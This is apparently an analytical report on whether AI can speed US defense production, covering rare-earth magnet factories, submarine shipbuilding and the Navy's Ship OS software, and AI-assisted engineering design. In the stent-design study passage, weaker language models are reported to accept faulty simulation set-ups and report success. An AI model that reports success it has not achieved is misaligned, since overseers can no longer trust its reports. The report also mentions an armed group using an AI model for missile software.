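The promised factory, called 10X, is to make 7,000 tons of magnets a year in Northlake, Texas. MP also plans to expand its first magnet factory, Independence, in nearby Fort Worth, from 1,000 tons a year to 3,000. Together they would make 10,000 tons a year, about 60% of what the US needed in 2020, counting magnets inside imported goods.

MP Materials (2026) announced a $200 million incentive package for the Northlake site in February 2026 and reported in May that it had broken ground. By August, builders were working on the foundations and the company had ordered the production equipment with the longest lead times, according to an investor call transcript in StatementDog's *MP Materials Corp. (MP) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Commissioning, when engineers start up and adjust the machines, should begin in 2028, according to GovConWire's *MP Materials, DOD Partner to Boost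 US Rare Earth Magnet Supply*. That would be roughly two and a half to three and a half years after the deal.

MP's Independence plant shows that much work can remain after a factory's equipment starts running. MP began building the plant in April 2022. In November 2025, the company still expected commercial production by the end of that year, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). It made its first magnets on full-scale equipment around then, but in the summer of 2026 it was still sending magnets to General Motors for qualification in vehicles. That August, the company expected commercial shipments to begin in the fourth quarter and production to reach 1,000 tons a year in 2027.

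On that schedule, Independence would take about four and a half years from groundbreaking to first commercial sale. If 10X took as long, it would start selling magnets in late 2030. MP has learned a lot from the first factory and should be able to move faster on the second, but 10X is also seven times the size of Independence's initial line. A missile manufacturer would then have to qualify the magnets for its own use.

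Neodymium is unlikely to limit 10X's output. Making 10,000 tons of magnets takes less than 4,000 tons of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, and in August MP expected to produce more than 1,000 tons of the oxide in the next quarter. Dysprosium is more likely to be a constraint. The same quantity of magnets requires between 50 and 1,000 tons of heavy rare earths, depending on how much heat the magnets must withstand. Kannan and colleagues calculate that Mountain Pass could yield less than 20 tons of dysprosium a year, even after a planned expansion.

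MP Materials finished building its first heavy rare-earth separation line in May 2026 and was about to start feeding material into it in August. It intends to produce 200 tons of dysprosium and terbium a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025). Most of the raw material will have to come from other mines or old magnets. Production of samarium, which matters for the hottest parts of weapons, should follow in 2028, three years after the Pentagon's loan.

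### The time to open a mine

MP started with an existing mine, which first opened in 1952. New mines take far longer to develop than magnet factories. The International Energy Agency's 2021 report on critical minerals found that major mines opened between 2010 and 2019 took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Exploration and feasibility studies took roughly 12 of those years, and planning and construction took four or five.

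Permitting overlaps with these stages, so it is hard to measure separately. In 2016, GAO examined mining plans that federal land agencies had approved over five years and found that reviews took about two years on average, ranging from about a month to more than 11 years. These figures exclude state permits and lawsuits. They suggest that permitting can delay some projects by many years, but that a typical mine would still take more than a decade to reach production without federal review.

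### Where AI could save time

Exploration is the longest stage and consists largely of deciding where to drill, so AI seems well suited to it. KoBold Metals, a California company, uses machine learning to combine geological maps, old drilling records and sensor data. In 2024, it announced that Mingomba, in Zambia, was a very large and rich copper deposit. Earlier owners had already found copper there, so AI helped mainly to establish the deposit's size. KoBold hoped to start production in the early 2030s.

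If AI cut the 12 years of exploration and studies in half, an average mine would still take about ten years. For missiles, the most useful discovery would be a dysprosium-rich clay outside China and Myanmar. Geologists would have to drill it, metallurgists would have to show they could extract the metal at a tolerable cost, and someone would have to build the mine. The new ore that is quickest to mine may be beside an existing mine. MP told investors that early drilling suggested there was more ore within the current pit at Mountain Pass.

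Researchers have also applied AI to separation chemistry. In 2022, Tongyu Liu and colleagues reported in *JACS Au* that they had trained a neural network on published experiments to predict how strongly a given molecule would pull each rare earth out of solution. They then made four new molecules, and the predictions matched their measurements well. A better molecule could reduce the number of separation steps and make plants smaller and cheaper.

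Before a separation plant can use such a molecule, chemists must make it in bulk and show that it survives repeated contact with acid. Engineers must then test it in a pilot plant with real ore, which contains impurities that laboratory solutions don't. MP's work on a new way of cleaning its ore gives some idea of the time involved. The company was testing the method at pilot scale in mid-2026 and expected to introduce it at full scale by 2028. AI had no reported part in that project, and a faster prediction probably wouldn't have removed most of the two years.

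A magnet that needs no scarce elements would avoid the problem. In 2025, researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to extract data on more than 67,000 magnetic compounds from scientific papers, and identified 25 previously unrecognized compounds that should stay magnetic at high temperatures. To be useful in a motor, a magnet must also resist the motor's own magnetic field, and dysprosium is valuable because it provides that resistance. The resistance depends on the size and arrangement of the grains inside the magnet as well as its chemical formula, so people have to make samples and measure them.

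In 2024, the British company Materials Nexus announced that AI had helped it design a magnet without rare earths in about three months, and that a laboratory at the University of Sheffield had made it. Three months is extremely fast for a new material. But if the new magnet is weaker than the one it replaces, engineers must fit a larger motor into the missile or accept less force on the fins, and either change requires new tests. Kannan and colleagues expect magnets with little or no heavy rare-earth content to take several years to reach the market at massive scale, even though companies have already announced breakthroughs.

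The greatest benefit of AI before 2030 may come from helping staff run rare-earth separation and magnet plants. MP's executives acknowledged in August that engineers and metallurgists were scarce, although they said hiring had become easier. Chinese manufacturers have had decades to learn how to run these plants. AI models that can diagnose a faulty separation line or plan the next test could make up for some of that missing experience in factories that already exist or will open soon. If such help cut the time between Independence's first full-scale magnets and its first expected sales from a year to six months, 10X could also save about six months. No one seems to have published a measurement of such savings.

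### Stockpiles, recycling and allied plants

A country worried about a war in the next few years might do better to stockpile materials. In *Out of Ammo*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) conclude that current American investments in critical materials are unlikely to yield enough for a war in 2027 or 2028. They recommend that the government stockpile long-lead parts and materials and continue efforts such as the Export-Import Bank's Project Vault, which is meant to ease mineral shortages.

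Weapons use small amounts of these materials, which makes stockpiling practical. Suppose that each Patriot interceptor contains 5 kilograms of rare-earth magnets and each small drone 200 grams, though both figures are guesses. A year's output of 2,000 interceptors and 300,000 drones would need 70 tons of magnets, or 7% of what Independence should be able to make in 2027. A five-year supply would be 350 tons. Even at a deliberately high price of $1,000 per kilogram, it would cost $350 million, less than the Pentagon's initial investment in MP.

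Stockpiled rare-earth oxide keeps well and can be made into magnets of any design, but in an emergency it is useless without plants to turn it into metal and then magnets. Stockpiled magnets are ready to use, but only in weapons that need that exact shape and grade, so an AI-designed missile with a new motor might not be able to use any of them.

Recycling magnets requires no new mining and can supply the heavy elements that Mountain Pass lacks. It still requires a plant, and in August 2026 MP was only about to break ground on one, with Apple as a customer. The supply of old magnets also depends on how many cars and electronic devices people discard.

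Allied countries already have some of the missing plants. MP has sold oxide to customers in Japan and South Korea, and a company in Vietnam turns some of it into metal. Lynas, an Australian company, announced in May 2025 that it had produced dysprosium oxide at its plant in Malaysia, a year before MP finished building its own heavy rare-earth line. The Pentagon had promised Lynas $258 million for a refinery in Texas, but by August 2025 the company was unsure whether it would build the plant. Adding a production line to a working foreign plant was evidently easier than building a new plant in America, although shipments from Malaysia or Japan might be at risk in a war with China.

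Stockpiles are least adequate if AI multiplies weapons production. At ten times the planned output, the five-year supply of magnets would last six months, and the Pentagon would have to take magnets from carmakers long before a new mine could open.

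## Nuclear submarines and the Navy's Ship OS software

Submarines also need scarce materials, but their builders are mainly short of finished parts and experienced workers. The US Navy's Virginia-class attack submarine gathers intelligence, hunts ships and other submarines, and fires cruise missiles at targets on land. The Navy has bought the class since fiscal 1998 and now pays about $5 billion per boat. In December 2025, it announced that AI software had cut one planning task at a submarine yard from 160 hours to under 10 minutes, but the yards still take about ten years to build a boat.

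### Orders, deliveries and delays

The Navy ordered two Virginia-class boats a year from fiscal 2011 to 2024 and one in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). It asked Congress for two in fiscal 2026. The builders have never produced two a year. They built 1.9 a year for about three years, but since 2022 they have built only 1.1 to 1.2. The rate was still in that range in October 2026, according to Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*.

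These rates measure progress on all boats under construction, so they can differ from the number the Navy receives in a given year. It received two in 2025, but GAO found that both were more than three years late. By the start of fiscal 2026, the Navy had ordered 41 Virginia-class boats and had 26 in service. At 1.15 a year, the builders would need about 13 years to deliver the other 15.

The Navy wants submarine production to reach 2.0 boats a year by 2028 and 2.33 by the early 2030s. The higher rate would let it work through the backlog and replace the three to five submarines the US plans to sell to Australia. To reach 2.0 on time, the builders would have to raise output by about three-quarters in two years. The program is already behind its recovery plan, according to the Navy's progress measures.

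Eric Labs, a naval analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, reports in *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (2026) that attack submarines now take about ten years to build, up from about six in the 2000s. Virginia-class boats are an average of four years behind the delivery dates in their original contracts. The delays grew slightly between 2025 and 2026, despite heavy spending to reduce them.

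Counting boats understates how much the yards are trying to do. Most of the newer Virginia-class boats have an extra hull section for cruise missiles, which adds about 25% to the work. The yards are also building the Columbia class, a much larger submarine that will carry nuclear missiles and takes about two and a half times as much work as an early Virginia. The Navy's goal is one Columbia and two Virginias a year, which would take about five times as much work as the pre-2011 pace of one early Virginia a year.

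### Why a boat takes ten years

Only two American shipyards can build nuclear-powered ships: Electric Boat, in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and Newport News, in Virginia. Workers weld thick steel into hull sections and install as much machinery, pipe and cable as they can while the ends are open. They then join the sections, finish the inside, test the reactor and other systems, and take the submarine to sea for trials.

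The order of work matters because a submarine has little room inside. If a pump for a lower deck is late, the yard can leave the section open and wait, or carry on and fit the pump later, which may mean removing finished pipework to reach the spot. GAO warns that out-of-sequence work can cause significant delays because workers have less room to move as the hull fills with equipment.

The first Columbia-class boat is a test of this. By November 2025, the builders had moved all its major components, some of them unfinished, to Electric Boat's yard in Groton, Connecticut. Groton had spare workers, and the move freed space elsewhere for the next two boats. The builders estimate that the plan will allow delivery more than a year before the current date of March 2029. The Navy is keeping that date until the builders show consistent improvement.

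Welding is slow because a failure could sink the boat or damage its reactor plant. Welders must qualify for particular kinds of joint, and inspectors check critical welds with methods such as X-rays and ultrasound. When they find a flaw, a welder grinds out the metal and rewelds the joint, and the inspectors check it again. AI might read the images faster, but it wouldn't shorten the repair. Flaws are sometimes found late. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that faulty welds had delayed the Virginia's new missile section.

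The yards also depend on about 16,000 suppliers. The Navy has called some 350 of them critical, and about 70% of those are sole sources. Castings and valves are typical of the parts that cause problems. A foundry has to pour a special alloy, let it cool, and machine it, and a hidden flaw may appear only after months of work. The Navy has traced 75% of its troublesome components to six metals and hopes to 3D print some of these parts. Late parts can hold up a whole yard. In October 2024, the head of Electric Boat's parent company said the yard would scale back some submarine work because major components had not arrived.

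A boat waiting for parts also takes up space the next boat needs. To make room, the two yards now send work to more than 20 other companies. Austal, a shipbuilder in Alabama, builds small sections, fits them out and sends them to Electric Boat by barge.

In October 2026, the defense company Anduril announced a far larger project, a $3.7 billion yard in Maryland to build parts for Virginia-class submarines. MarineLink's *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production* (2026) reports that site preparation was to begin immediately and that the yard should start operating in 2030. Even with ample funding and firm Navy support, the yard will therefore open too late to help meet the 2028 target.

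### Hiring, turnover and rework

Labs thinks workforce problems have probably been the biggest cause of delay in recent years. Many experienced shipbuilders have retired or soon will, and the yards have had trouble finding and keeping replacements.

According to a 2024 press account of a Navy consulting contract, the Navy, the submarine builders and their suppliers need more than 100,000 new workers over a decade. That figure is hard to check, but a rough calculation shows how many more the yards might need. A Navy admiral said in 2022 that 5 million hours of labor was half the work of building a Virginia-class submarine, so a boat takes about 10 million. Going from 1.15 boats a year to two would therefore take another 8.5 million hours a year, or about 4,250 more full-time workers at 2,000 hours each. This estimate excludes the extra work for the larger hull, the Columbia class and the replacement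 of workers who quit.

Hiring alone has not raised output. The two builders hired 41% more people in 2023 than the year before and beat their hiring target in 2024, yet Virginia-class production fell from 1.2 to about 1.15 boats a year. Late parts account for some of the decline. New workers also add little at first and take up the time of experienced colleagues, who have to teach them and check their work.

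A welding or machining course at the Navy-backed training center in Danville, Virginia, lasts about four months, while an apprenticeship at Newport News takes at least four years. NTSA's *Maritime Workforce Education Isn’t Working, Report Finds* describes a study which found that skilled-trades training programs produce too few workers, partly because many trainees drop out.

Turnover determines how much of this training a yard gets to use. Suppose a yard's workforce stays the same size and everyone is equally likely to leave. If 20% leave each year, about 41% of the workers at any time will have been there at least four years, compared with 66% if 10% leave. In real yards, new hires probably leave more often than veterans, so lower turnover may not reduce the share of beginners as neatly.

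Labs reports that Electric Boat's voluntary attrition has fallen below 10% a year. If it stays there, the yard's workforce should become more experienced over the next few years, even without better software.

Inexperienced workers slow construction partly because more of their work has to be redone. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of a veteran's welds pass inspection and 80% of a beginner's do. Out of 1,000 welds, the veteran has to redo 50 and the beginner 200. Each failed weld takes up a welder's and an inspector's time again, and the repair may keep electricians or pipefitters out of the compartment. The Navy has named poor "first time quality," at both yards and suppliers, as one of the main reasons for the low production rate.

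Pay is a large part of the problem. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that new workers leave because they can earn similar wages in less demanding jobs. Housing near the northeastern yards is also expensive. The Navy has begun paying for higher wages, and one submarine builder said this had already helped with hiring and retention. But a yard that builds Coast Guard ships lost several workers in two weeks to a neighbor that had raised wages with Navy help, so some of the money is moving shipbuilders between yards instead of adding to their number.

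AI could help beginners by finding the right drawing, explaining a procedure or warning that a job isn't ready to start, but it can't give them years of practice at welding in a cramped compartment. Robots that could do such work instead are a separate question.

### What Ship OS does

Ship OS, short for Shipbuilding Operating System, is a $448 million project that the Navy announced with the software company Palantir on December 9, 2025. It uses Palantir's Foundry and Artificial Intelligence Platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Navy Turns to Palantir in Push to Speed Shipbuilding* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* (2025) reports that the first phase covers both submarine builders, three government yards that repair submarines, and more than 100 suppliers.

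A shipyard keeps its information in many systems, which may separately record orders and stock, the building schedule, and inspection results. Ship OS combines data from these systems without replacing them, a Navy spokesperson said in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025). The Navy wants managers to use the combined data to find bottlenecks, speed up engineering paperwork, and anticipate problems.

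Suppose a foundry reports that a valve will be six weeks late. If the data is in separate systems, the buyer might know about the delay while the foreman who needs the valve does not. With the data in one place, the software could identify which job needs the valve, which other jobs must wait for that job, and which crews would be idle. It could then suggest other work for those crews, or find the same valve in stock for a later boat.

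The Navy could use better data. According to Oakley, it took several months to give GAO a list of its investments in submarine suppliers and shipyards, partly because different offices kept their records in different systems.

### What the pilots measured

The two best-known results come from trials in 2025. *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (U.S. Navy, 2025) reports that the time needed for schedule planning at Electric Boat fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, the time needed for material reviews fell from weeks to under an hour.

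Both figures come from the Navy, which did not explain how it measured them. It is unclear whether the 160 hours went into a schedule for a whole submarine or for one workshop's next few weeks, or how often planners have to repeat the job. The 10 minutes may cover only the software's running time and not the time people spend correcting its output. Most importantly, the figures don't show whether the software's schedules are any good. A useful trial would have compared how closely the yard managed to follow the old and new schedules.

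The Portsmouth result is even harder to interpret. In manufacturing, a "material review" often means deciding whether to use, repair or scrap a part that doesn't meet its specification, but the term could also cover checking whether the parts for a job are available. The "weeks" probably include time when the paperwork was waiting for someone to review it. If the "hour" counts only processing time, the comparison exaggerates the gain. If an engineer still has to approve the decision, the paperwork may still have to wait.

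The Maritime Executive describes the trials' combined savings as hundreds of hours of labor. That is useful for a planning office, but it is a tiny share of the labor a shipyard uses.

### Four weeks out of ten years

At 40 hours a week, 160 hours is four weeks of one planner's time, or 0.0016% of the 10 million hours of labor in a boat. Even if all construction had stopped while the planner worked, eliminating the wait would shorten a ten-year build by less than 1%, which is the limit under Amdahl's law however fast the software runs. In practice, planners work while construction continues, so the direct saving in calendar time is probably close to zero.

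The saving could be larger if planners repeat the task often. The table compares the savings from producing one schedule, producing a new schedule every week, and, indirectly, coordinating work better. The last row is based on guesses that a tenth of all labor goes into waiting, out-of-sequence work and rework, and that better schedules prevent a fifth of that labor.

| Saving | Labor saved per boat | Share of 10 million hours | Likely effect on delivery |
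|---|---|---|---|
| One 160-hour schedule | 160 hours | 0.0016% | None |
| A 160-hour schedule every week for ten years | About 83,000 hours | 0.83% | Little or none |
| A fifth of the time lost to waiting and rework | 200,000 hours | 2% | Possibly months |

The case for Ship OS therefore depends on the last row. If the software keeps a crew of 20 from losing one eight-hour shift, it saves as many hours as the Electric Boat pilot did. It may also save calendar time, because a missing part can hold up every trade that needs the same compartment. For example, if late parts caused a third of the four-year average delay, and earlier warnings and better schedules prevented a quarter of that portion, the boat would arrive four months sooner.

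A warning helps only if the yard has other work ready for the crew or the supplier can deliver sooner. As with Patriot motors, rescheduling does little when the supplier is already at full capacity. If nearly every compartment is waiting for something, even an ideal schedule will leave some workers idle.

The gains might come sooner in repair than in construction. Portsmouth repairs submarines but doesn't build them. According to Labs, about a third of the Navy's 48 attack submarines are in or awaiting maintenance, against a goal of 20%. Meeting that goal today would make about six more submarines available, as many as the builders produce in five years at the current rate.

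From fiscal 2016 to 2025, the four government yards finished attack submarine maintenance late 89% of the time, according to a GAO (2026) review published in August and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Navy attack submarine maintenance has been done on time just 11%* (2026). Faster reviews of material can remove only some of those delays, because the yards are also short of workers, working facilities and spare parts.

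### The first year

Navy officials said at the launch that Palantir's pay depends heavily on measurable results. As an example, they described cutting a particular valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production*. This was a target the software had not yet met.

A two-month improvement would be worth having, but its effect on a submarine's schedule depends on when the yard needs the valve. If the valve normally arrives early and waits in a warehouse, the boat won't be finished any sooner. If the yard is holding a compartment open for it, the boat could be finished up to two months sooner. Reliability may matter more than speed, because a yard can order a valve 12 months ahead if it always takes 12 months, but can't plan around one that takes anywhere from eight months to 18. A supplier could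 also meet the target by putting that valve ahead of other parts the yard needs just as much.

Production was still 1.1 to 1.2 boats a year in October 2026, so Ship OS had evidently not transformed output in its first ten months. This is weak evidence against the software, because the Navy was still extending it to suppliers, and workers had done most of the construction on the boats nearing delivery before it arrived.

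GAO's 2026 audits suggest that the Navy may find it hard to tell whether the software works. The Pentagon has put more than $10 billion into submarine yards and suppliers since fiscal 2018. Oakley reports that, in a sample of 15 large investments from that program, officials had recorded the starting point, the expected result and the progress toward it for only a few. Only three files had any monthly updates, and two had quarterly reports. The Pentagon also hasn't worked out how much more money it will need, or for how long. It agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix both problems.

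### How to tell whether deliveries rose

A rise in submarine deliveries would not by itself show that Ship OS had worked. The software's introduction coincides with changes in wages and training, new suppliers and outsourced sections, and attrition at Electric Boat had already fallen by April 2026. Results will also be slow to appear. At the current pace, a boat begun in 2026 will arrive in about 2036, but the Ship OS contract runs for only two years, after which the Navy wants the companies to pay for the software themselves.

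The best early evidence would come from suppliers. More than 100 are due to join, so the Navy could randomly choose some to connect several months before the rest and compare how often each group delivers on time. It already tracks the parts that the building sequence depends on. If late deliveries fell clearly faster among the suppliers that joined first, the software would be the most likely explanation.

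Inside the yards, the Navy could record the hours crews spend waiting, redoing work or working out of sequence, and compare boats of the same version at the same stage of construction. The result would be less certain because there are only two builders and few boats. If Ship OS speeds up construction, these hours should fall, and total labor hours per boat should fall by more than workers' practice would explain. If only planning hours fell, Ship OS would have made the planning office cheaper to run without speeding up the submarines.

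Whether the companies keep paying for the software would be a weaker test. A yard might pay for software that saves its planners four weeks at a time even if no submarine were delivered sooner. The contract for Anduril's Maryland yard uses a better measure, since the Navy will pay up to $2.9 billion only as the yard demonstrates production.

### A submarine that is easier to build

AI might save more labor by improving the boat's design than by improving its schedule. Labs gives the example of leaving enough room for pipes and cable conduits to run straight, so that workers have fewer bends to make and fit. On a boat that takes 10 million labor hours, a design that cut the work by 10% would save a million hours, five times as much as the scheduling example in the table.

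Such a saving would come too late for the Virginia class, whose next version will have very few design changes. In November 2026, the Navy was exploring AI-assisted design for the submarine that will follow, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs "Super Intelligence" role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*. The Navy expects to buy the first of those boats in 2040 at the earliest. If the yards still needed ten years to build it, it would not arrive before 2050. Finishing the design early would help only if the Navy also bought the boat sooner.

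## AI in engineering design, and the tests that remain

A submarine takes so long to build that designing it faster barely changes the delivery date. Design takes up a larger share of the schedule for a missile, a drone or an engine part, so AI can help more there. Engineers train AI models to approximate slow physics simulations, and they use software that automatically searches thousands of shapes. More recently, they have let language models run the design software.

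### Approximating a slow simulation

Engineers normally use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to predict how air flows around a wing. The software divides the space around the wing into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them. A surrogate is a neural network trained on the results of many such calculations so that it can estimate the airflow around a new shape without solving the equations.

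*A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate model for a standard airliner shape that NASA publishes for research. The team works for Luminary, a company whose software ran the simulations. They began with about 2,300 simulations, varying seven features of the wing and fuselage as well as the aircraft's speed and its angle to the oncoming air.

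The network takes in the shape and flight conditions and predicts the pressure at each point on the surface. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the simulated pressures. The team made 500 passes through the training set and held back a tenth of the simulations to check that the network had not just memorized the others.

The surrogate's predictions of lift, drag and the tendency of the nose to tip up or down had an R² above 0.99, meaning they accounted for more than 99% of the variation between cases. But this score measures only how well the surrogate matches other simulations. Measurements on a physical model in a wind tunnel differed from its predictions, especially around the shock wave that forms over the wing near the speed of sound. One likely reason is that the simulated wing was rigid, whereas the physical wing bends in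 the tunnel, where its tip rises by about 25 millimeters and twists by half a degree.

The team then trained a small second network on tunnel measurements at 14 combinations of speed and angle to correct the surrogate's predictions. At four other combinations, the corrected predictions were off by an average of 2.3–2.7% of the range of measured pressures. The surrogate helped extend the tunnel data to other speeds and angles, but correcting it still required those data. The measurements covered only one aircraft shape, so it is unclear whether the correction would work for others.

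Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, write that one car simulation can take hours, while a neural surrogate takes milliseconds to seconds. A one-second surrogate would be 10,800 times faster than a three-hour simulation.

That comparison leaves out the time needed to generate the training data. At three hours each, 2,300 simulations take 6,900 hours of computing. A team comparing 200 shapes would do better to simulate them all directly. A surrogate is worth training when engineers will compare thousands of variants or keep using it for years.

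### Errors outside the training data

Nerrise and colleagues tested how well surrogates cope with unfamiliar vehicles. They measured error across the whole surface of each car:

error = √Σ(predicted − simulated)² / √Σ(simulated)²

A perfect prediction scores 0%. A useless model that predicted zero everywhere would score 100%.

One study tested five surrogate models trained on 436 simulations of one family of cars. The most accurate, GeoTransolver, had a pressure error of about 4% on other cars from that family. On four different families of vehicles, without retraining, its error was between 74% and 127%, where 100% is the error from predicting zero.

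The other simulations used different software, air speeds and ways of modeling turbulence, as well as different shapes, and the error was highest for ordinary road cars fairly similar to the original cars. A weapons team that combined simulations from several contractors might have the same problem.

When Nerrise and colleagues retrained GeoTransolver on ten simulations from each new family, its error fell to 8–24%. But a new network with the same design, trained from scratch on the same simulations, had slightly lower errors, of 7–20%. Across all five surrogates, retraining beat starting from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Training a surrogate on one kind of vehicle may therefore help little with the next.

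Automated search makes these errors more dangerous. If a program uses a surrogate to rank 100,000 missile shapes by drag, the top shape may really have low drag, or the surrogate may have underestimated it. The more shapes the program considers, the more likely it is to find one whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Engineers can guard against this by running a full simulation of the best candidates, if the simulation is accurate.

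Hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound, is a particularly hard case. The air around the vehicle becomes hot enough to change chemically, which affects how much heat reaches the surface. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes that simulations of this chemistry take so much computation that only a handful are available for training a model.

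*Learning 3D Hypersonic Flow with Physics-Enhanced Neural Fields* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Savarino, 2026) models a single shape, NASA's Orion capsule, at different angles to keep the problem manageable. The resulting surrogate model could help plan how Orion flies but not design a new vehicle. Slower flight is easier to model but still difficult. *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (Salesses and Sainvitu, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest run by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to predict pressure and friction on an airliner. Salesses and Sainvitu write that accurate surrogates for realistic aircraft remain hard to build from limited data.

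One remedy is to use the surrogate only for a first guess. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), a conventional solver starts from the surrogate's prediction and finishes the calculation. This saves less time than using the surrogate alone, but the result is as accurate as ordinary CFD. It also keeps the errors of ordinary CFD, such as those from treating a flexible wing as rigid.

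### A language model redesigns a part

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra work on the design of a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. A stent is not a weapon, but the task resembles much other mechanical design because the metal bends permanently, surfaces press against each other, and each simulation takes about two hours.

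The model could change about 1,650 values that define the stent's shape. It wrote a file of new values, and other software built a digital version of the part, simulated its expansion, and returned the strain at every bend. The aim was to reduce the strain in the most strained bends without using more metal or making the expanded stent narrower. The model was limited to 15 simulations, including one of the original design.

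GPT-6 Astra reduced the strain by 32% for about $19 in model fees. Tosca, an established industrial program for improving shapes, managed about 10% with the same number of simulations before it stopped improving. Tosca moves the surface in small steps, whereas the language model changed the stent's proportions. The model's first three designs produced three-quarters of its improvement.

The researchers also tested whether the model was using the simulation results or relying only on general knowledge. They shuffled the strain figures so that each bend was given another bend's result. The model then no longer directed its changes at the bends that were actually under the most strain, which is good evidence that it had been using the results.

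The 15 simulations took two hours each, for a total of 30 hours, and most ran one after another. A faster language model would therefore hardly have shortened the project. A surrogate model would not have helped much either, since training one would probably have required far more than 15 simulations.

The researchers used a more detailed simulation, which included squeezing the stent onto its balloon, to check an earlier GPT-6 Astra design. The design had reduced strain by 25% in the quick simulation, but the reduction was only 14% in the detailed one. The worst damage was much lower than in the original stent, but the new design took 16% more force to squeeze, and some of its tips touched. The quick simulation left out the squeezing, so the model got no feedback on either problem.

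A person also had to set up the simulation. Starostina and colleagues found that weaker language models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. Stronger models may soon set up simulations reliably, but a faulty set-up is hard to notice when the only check is another simulation.

### ChatBearing's three minutes

Researchers at Chongqing University built ChatBearing, an AI agent for engineering bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn with little friction. They published their results in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defense engineering journal. This account comes from Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed*, a Mexican university's summary of a South China Morning Post article.

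ChatBearing combines a language model with calculation tools and a database of thousands of bearing records. It works out the requirements, calculates the loads, chooses a bearing, predicts how long it will last, and revises the design if it finds an error. Researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric-car drivetrains. Design time reportedly fell from several hours to under three minutes, and the bearings' total weight also fell.

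Bearing design is a small part of a weapon program, even under generous assumptions. If a new helicopter needed 200 separate bearing designs, at three hours each, one engineer would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks, to complete them. With ChatBearing, the job would take about 10 hours. If everything else had to wait for the bearings, the helicopter would arrive almost 15 weeks sooner, a saving of about 2.4% on a 12-year program. In practice, other engineers would design the rest of the helicopter at the same time, so the saving would be close to zero.

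The speed could be more useful when a design keeps changing. If a change to the gearbox shifts the loads, engineers can recalculate every bearing the same day. They could also compare hundreds of gearbox layouts instead of a few, and perhaps find a lighter one. That would improve the helicopter more than it would shorten the schedule.

A bearing for a demanding job also needs extensive testing. *Design and experiment of the turbopump bearing* (Tao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes a bearing designed for the fuel pump of a reusable Chinese rocket engine, with no reported help from AI. The team built equipment to run it at normal and very low temperatures, started and stopped it repeatedly, and then inspected the balls and their tracks for damage. Bearings from the same batch then went into an engine that ignited successfully more than ten times. ChatBearing might have shortened the calculations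 before these tests, but not the tests.

Claims that AI has cut Chinese weapon development from years to months go far beyond the bearing result. To support them, China would have to publish the start and fielding dates of two comparable weapons, one developed with AI and one without. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that language models are still largely shut out of China's classified weapons networks and that many of the experiments are exploratory. ChatBearing therefore seems unlikely to have shortened any weapon program by much so far.

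### From computer to test stand

Small, self-contained hardware can move from design to first test quickly. The Dubai company LEAP 71's Noyron software generates engine designs from physical formulas and rules written by the company's engineers. It is more like an automated engineering handbook than a language model. In 2024 Noyron designed a small kerosene-fueled rocket engine. LEAP 71 went from final specification to manufacturing in less than two weeks, had the engine 3D printed in copper, and test-fired it successfully in Britain that June.

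New materials have taken longer. In 2020, students in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used conventional simulations to look for a stronger aluminum alloy for 3D printing, but they failed to beat the best existing one. Researchers later used machine learning and found a promising recipe after evaluating only 40 compositions. In October 2025, they reported that printed samples of the alloy were about five times as strong as cast aluminum.

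A first test shows that a design can work, but not how often it works, how long it lasts or whether a factory can make a thousand good copies.

The same gap applies to armed groups that use AI in place of engineers. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a report by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to the report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three missile programs. The work included writing flight software and running a simulation, which takes little more than a computer. The group would have to build and fly the missiles to find out whether they worked.

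### Why reliability takes so many trials

Parts that work separately can fail together. A seeker may pass every laboratory test and then lose its target because the rocket motor shakes it. Heat can bend a fin, which alters the airflow around it and changes how much heat it receives. Engineers can simulate such effects if they anticipate them, but they can't easily simulate errors on the production line. Some of the faults that delayed the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile were quality problems, not design flaws.

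Even a sound design needs repeated trials. If each missile works with probability R and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is Rⁿ. To show with 90% confidence that at least 95% of its missiles work, the military needs enough trials that a design with exactly 95% reliability would have less than a 10% chance of passing them all. Since 0.95⁴⁴ is 0.105 and 0.95⁴⁵ is 0.099, it needs 45 trials without a failure. The number rises steeply if the military requires higher reliability or if one trial fails.

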